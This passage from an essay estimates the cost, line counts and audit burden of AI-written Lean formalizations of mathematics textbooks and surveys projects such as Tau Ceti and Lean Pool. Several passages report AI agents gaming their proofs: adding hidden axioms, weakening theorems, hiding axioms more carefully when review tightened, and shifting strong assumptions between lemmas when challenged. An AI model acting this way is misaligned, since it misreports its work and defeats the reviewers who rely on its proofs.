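At 50 to 400 lines per page, the nine books would take 250,000 to 2 million lines, which is less than Mathlib. This first estimate is probably too low. AutoformBot finished only 71% of the statements in its 26 books, and Rammal and colleagues stopped work on each book when further progress became too expensive, so their line counts leave out many of the hardest proofs. VSCL has 1.7 million lines for the roughly 680 pages of Higham's book, or 2,500 lines per page, although the library may also contain material from elsewhere. VSCL is the closest match in subject, and its figure is similar to Axiom's. Ten million lines is therefore a more realistic guess for a complete AI-written version of the nine books.

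The total depends most on the assumed number of lines per page. Choosing twice as many textbooks would only double the total, but the highest figure for lines per page is almost 60 times the lowest. Part of the difference comes from how much of the material Mathlib already covers. AutoformBot needed only 11 lines per page for a course on functional analysis, probably because Mathlib already had most of it.

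The number of lines is a poor predictor of time or cost. Axiom's agents wrote about 1.8 million lines a day for the classification, and at that rate 14.5 million lines would take about eight days. At Barendregt and Wiedijk's rate, one person would need about 100 years to formalize 5,000 pages, and these books are harder than undergraduate ones.

At $200 a page, the nine books would cost $1 million. AutoformBot's figures support this price. Rammal and colleagues convert all their computing into the equivalent number of ordinary input tokens. At $5 per million tokens, the price that Gloeckle and colleagues' figures imply, the 26 books cost about $920,000, or $220 a page. This is close to the cost per page of the combinatorics textbook, although the cost per line is more than twice as high. But costs vary widely around this average. By the same calculation, the notes on partial differential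 equations cost about $110 a page. Notes on representations of Lie groups, a subject in algebra, cost about $1,400 a page, and the agents finished only 40% of the statements in them. At these two rates, all 5,000 pages would cost between about $550,000 and $7 million.

Someone who needs a single theorem can spend far less. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, the result that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes.

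Estimates of this kind also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the fifth morning, the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks to finish a theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

### Definitions, audits and merging

If writing the code takes weeks and costs a few million dollars at most, it is probably no longer the main obstacle. People still have to make sure that the definitions are right and that the parts fit together.

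Gloeckle and colleagues' agents defined the same kind of partition, a way of splitting a number into parts, in three chapters. Another agent then wrote a shared definition. Two chapters switched to it, but the third had 8,000 lines of code built on its own definition, so the agents kept that definition and proved it equivalent to the shared one.

In a second, worse case of duplication, the agents wrote two definitions of a procedure that the textbook takes five pages to explain, and both were wrong in different ways. They proved the lemmas that happened to be true for a wrong definition and left comments and counterexamples on the false ones, but none of them fixed the definitions. The team eventually had to interrupt the run several times and ask for detailed reports on what was blocking progress.

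These problems arose within one book. Rammal and colleagues formalized each of their 26 books separately, and they say people still have to choose the order of the books and reconcile their conventions. The two Sobolev libraries in Lean show that human-led projects have the same problem.

Rammal and colleagues also found that some agents cheated by adding hidden axioms, weakening a theorem, or replacing a complicated object, such as a curved space, with an oversimplified one, which affected every theorem that used it. Stricter review reduced the cheating, but some agents hid their axioms more carefully in response.

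Auditing the nine books would take roughly 2,500 hours, which is over a year of work for one person. This assumes 5,000 statements, with two people each spending 15 minutes comparing every statement with the textbook. Rammal and colleagues counted about 4,000 statements in 4,100 pages, or roughly one per page. The estimate leaves out supporting definitions, of which there may be several for each statement. Auditing Fermat's Last Theorem is much easier because there is only one final statement, which was already in Mathlib. Auditing a particular safety claim falls somewhere in between, because an engineer has to check only the definitions that the claim depends on.

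Merging everything into Mathlib would take far longer than writing it. From August 2025 to October 2026, Mathlib grew by about 43,000 lines a month. At that rate, 2 million lines would take almost four years and 10 million almost twenty, even if the maintainers accepted nothing else. Experts could shorten the AI-written proofs first, but that is also slow.

### Would an AI-written library collapse?

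AI systems could instead write and maintain a library outside Mathlib. In *sloplib* (February 2026), Buzzard asked other Lean users what exactly would go wrong with this. He imagined proofs ten times as long as necessary and definitions that nobody had designed for reuse. But such a library could soon let mathematicians state problems that Mathlib is years from being able to express.

Joseph Myers replied that if each layer of a theory is ten times too long because it repeats the layer below in slightly different forms, a theory with three layers is 1,000 times too long. Another user, Bryan Wang, worried that such a library would no longer run on an ordinary mathematician's computer.

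Chris Henson said that checking AI-written definitions takes him a lot of effort, while Buzzard expected it to take little time. The estimate of 2,500 hours for nine books supports Henson's view, though it is small compared with 100 years of writing proofs by hand.

Shreyas Srinivas described using GPT-5.2 to try to formalize a famous theorem about the limits of agreement between computers. The model added unreasonably strong assumptions to its lemmas. When he objected, it moved them to other lemmas or changed the definitions. Buzzard asked how he knew that paying for a better model wouldn't solve the problem.

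By September, some evidence supported Buzzard's view. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records dependencies between statements and lets agents search for results to reuse. The final proof combines 29,500 theorems in many layers, and its length did not make it unmanageable. Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He concluded from Anthropic's proof that AI-written formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon". This answers part of Myers's objection, but a proof with a single goal is an easier test than a library that engineers, probabilists and numerical analysts all have to use.

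The amount of code also makes it hard for people to notice a proof that exploits a bug in Lean, such as the very short bogus one in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Nobody could have ruled out a similar trick in Anthropic's proof by reading its 13 million lines, but Anthropic ran two external checkers on it.

### Tau Ceti, Lean Pool, Palomar and Hex

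Several new projects try to get the speed of AI without the disorder. Tau Ceti is the closest to Buzzard's idea. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, is setting it up with the Mathlib Initiative. According to Tau Ceti's own description, people decide in written roadmaps what the library should contain, and AI systems write all the code. AI reviewers then judge each contribution against public, human-written rules. They are supposed to look for wrong or empty statements and for proofs that only move the difficulty elsewhere, and to check generality, naming and the reuse of existing results.

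Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions and uses its definitions. Its organizers won't submit code to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors may adopt and improve anything they find useful. A program regularly moves Tau Ceti to a recent version of Mathlib and AI workers repair whatever breaks, so much of the upkeep is automatic. Contributors can register what they plan to work on so that others don't duplicate it. The organizers acknowledge that AI-written definitions can't be trusted at first. They expect trust to grow as people use the definitions to prove further theorems and connect them to other parts of mathematics. Like tests of a specification, these uses may miss a subtle mistake.

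Lean Pool accepts finished projects by people or AI and doesn't try to unify them. It had 406 projects when it reached 14.9 million lines, almost six times the size of Mathlib. Each project must work with the latest Mathlib and use only the three standard axioms, and a language model reviews whether it is significant enough. The whole collection takes about an hour and a half to build, so Wang's worry about size hasn't come true yet.

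Palomar is a public register of results. The Lean FRO describes it as a record of what Lean has verified, with the exact statement of each result, the libraries it depends on and the reviewers' comments. This would help an engineer find out whether a theorem already exists and read its statement. Unlike Lean Pool, Palomar doesn't keep the proofs working when Lean changes.

In Hex, the Lean FRO's staff write specifications for algebra programs, and AI agents write the programs and the proofs that they are correct. The organization says these programs are already competitive with the best unverified software. Hex is the only one of the four projects mainly about computation. Fast, verified algebra could help with polynomial certificates, such as sums of squares, but it doesn't replace a theory of rounding error.

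These projects cover little of the mathematics that engineers need. The Lean FRO's plan for September 2026 to February 2027 lists four themes for Tau Ceti. Three are in pure mathematics (universal covers, the Jacobian challenge and reductive algebraic groups), and the fourth is partial differential equations. The plan doesn't mention random processes, control or numerical analysis.

Engineers could change this by writing a roadmap for control theory. They would have to choose the definitions and put the theorems in order, which AI systems still do badly. They would also need someone to pay for the AI, because Tau Ceti has almost no budget and expects contributors to cover the cost of the code they submit.
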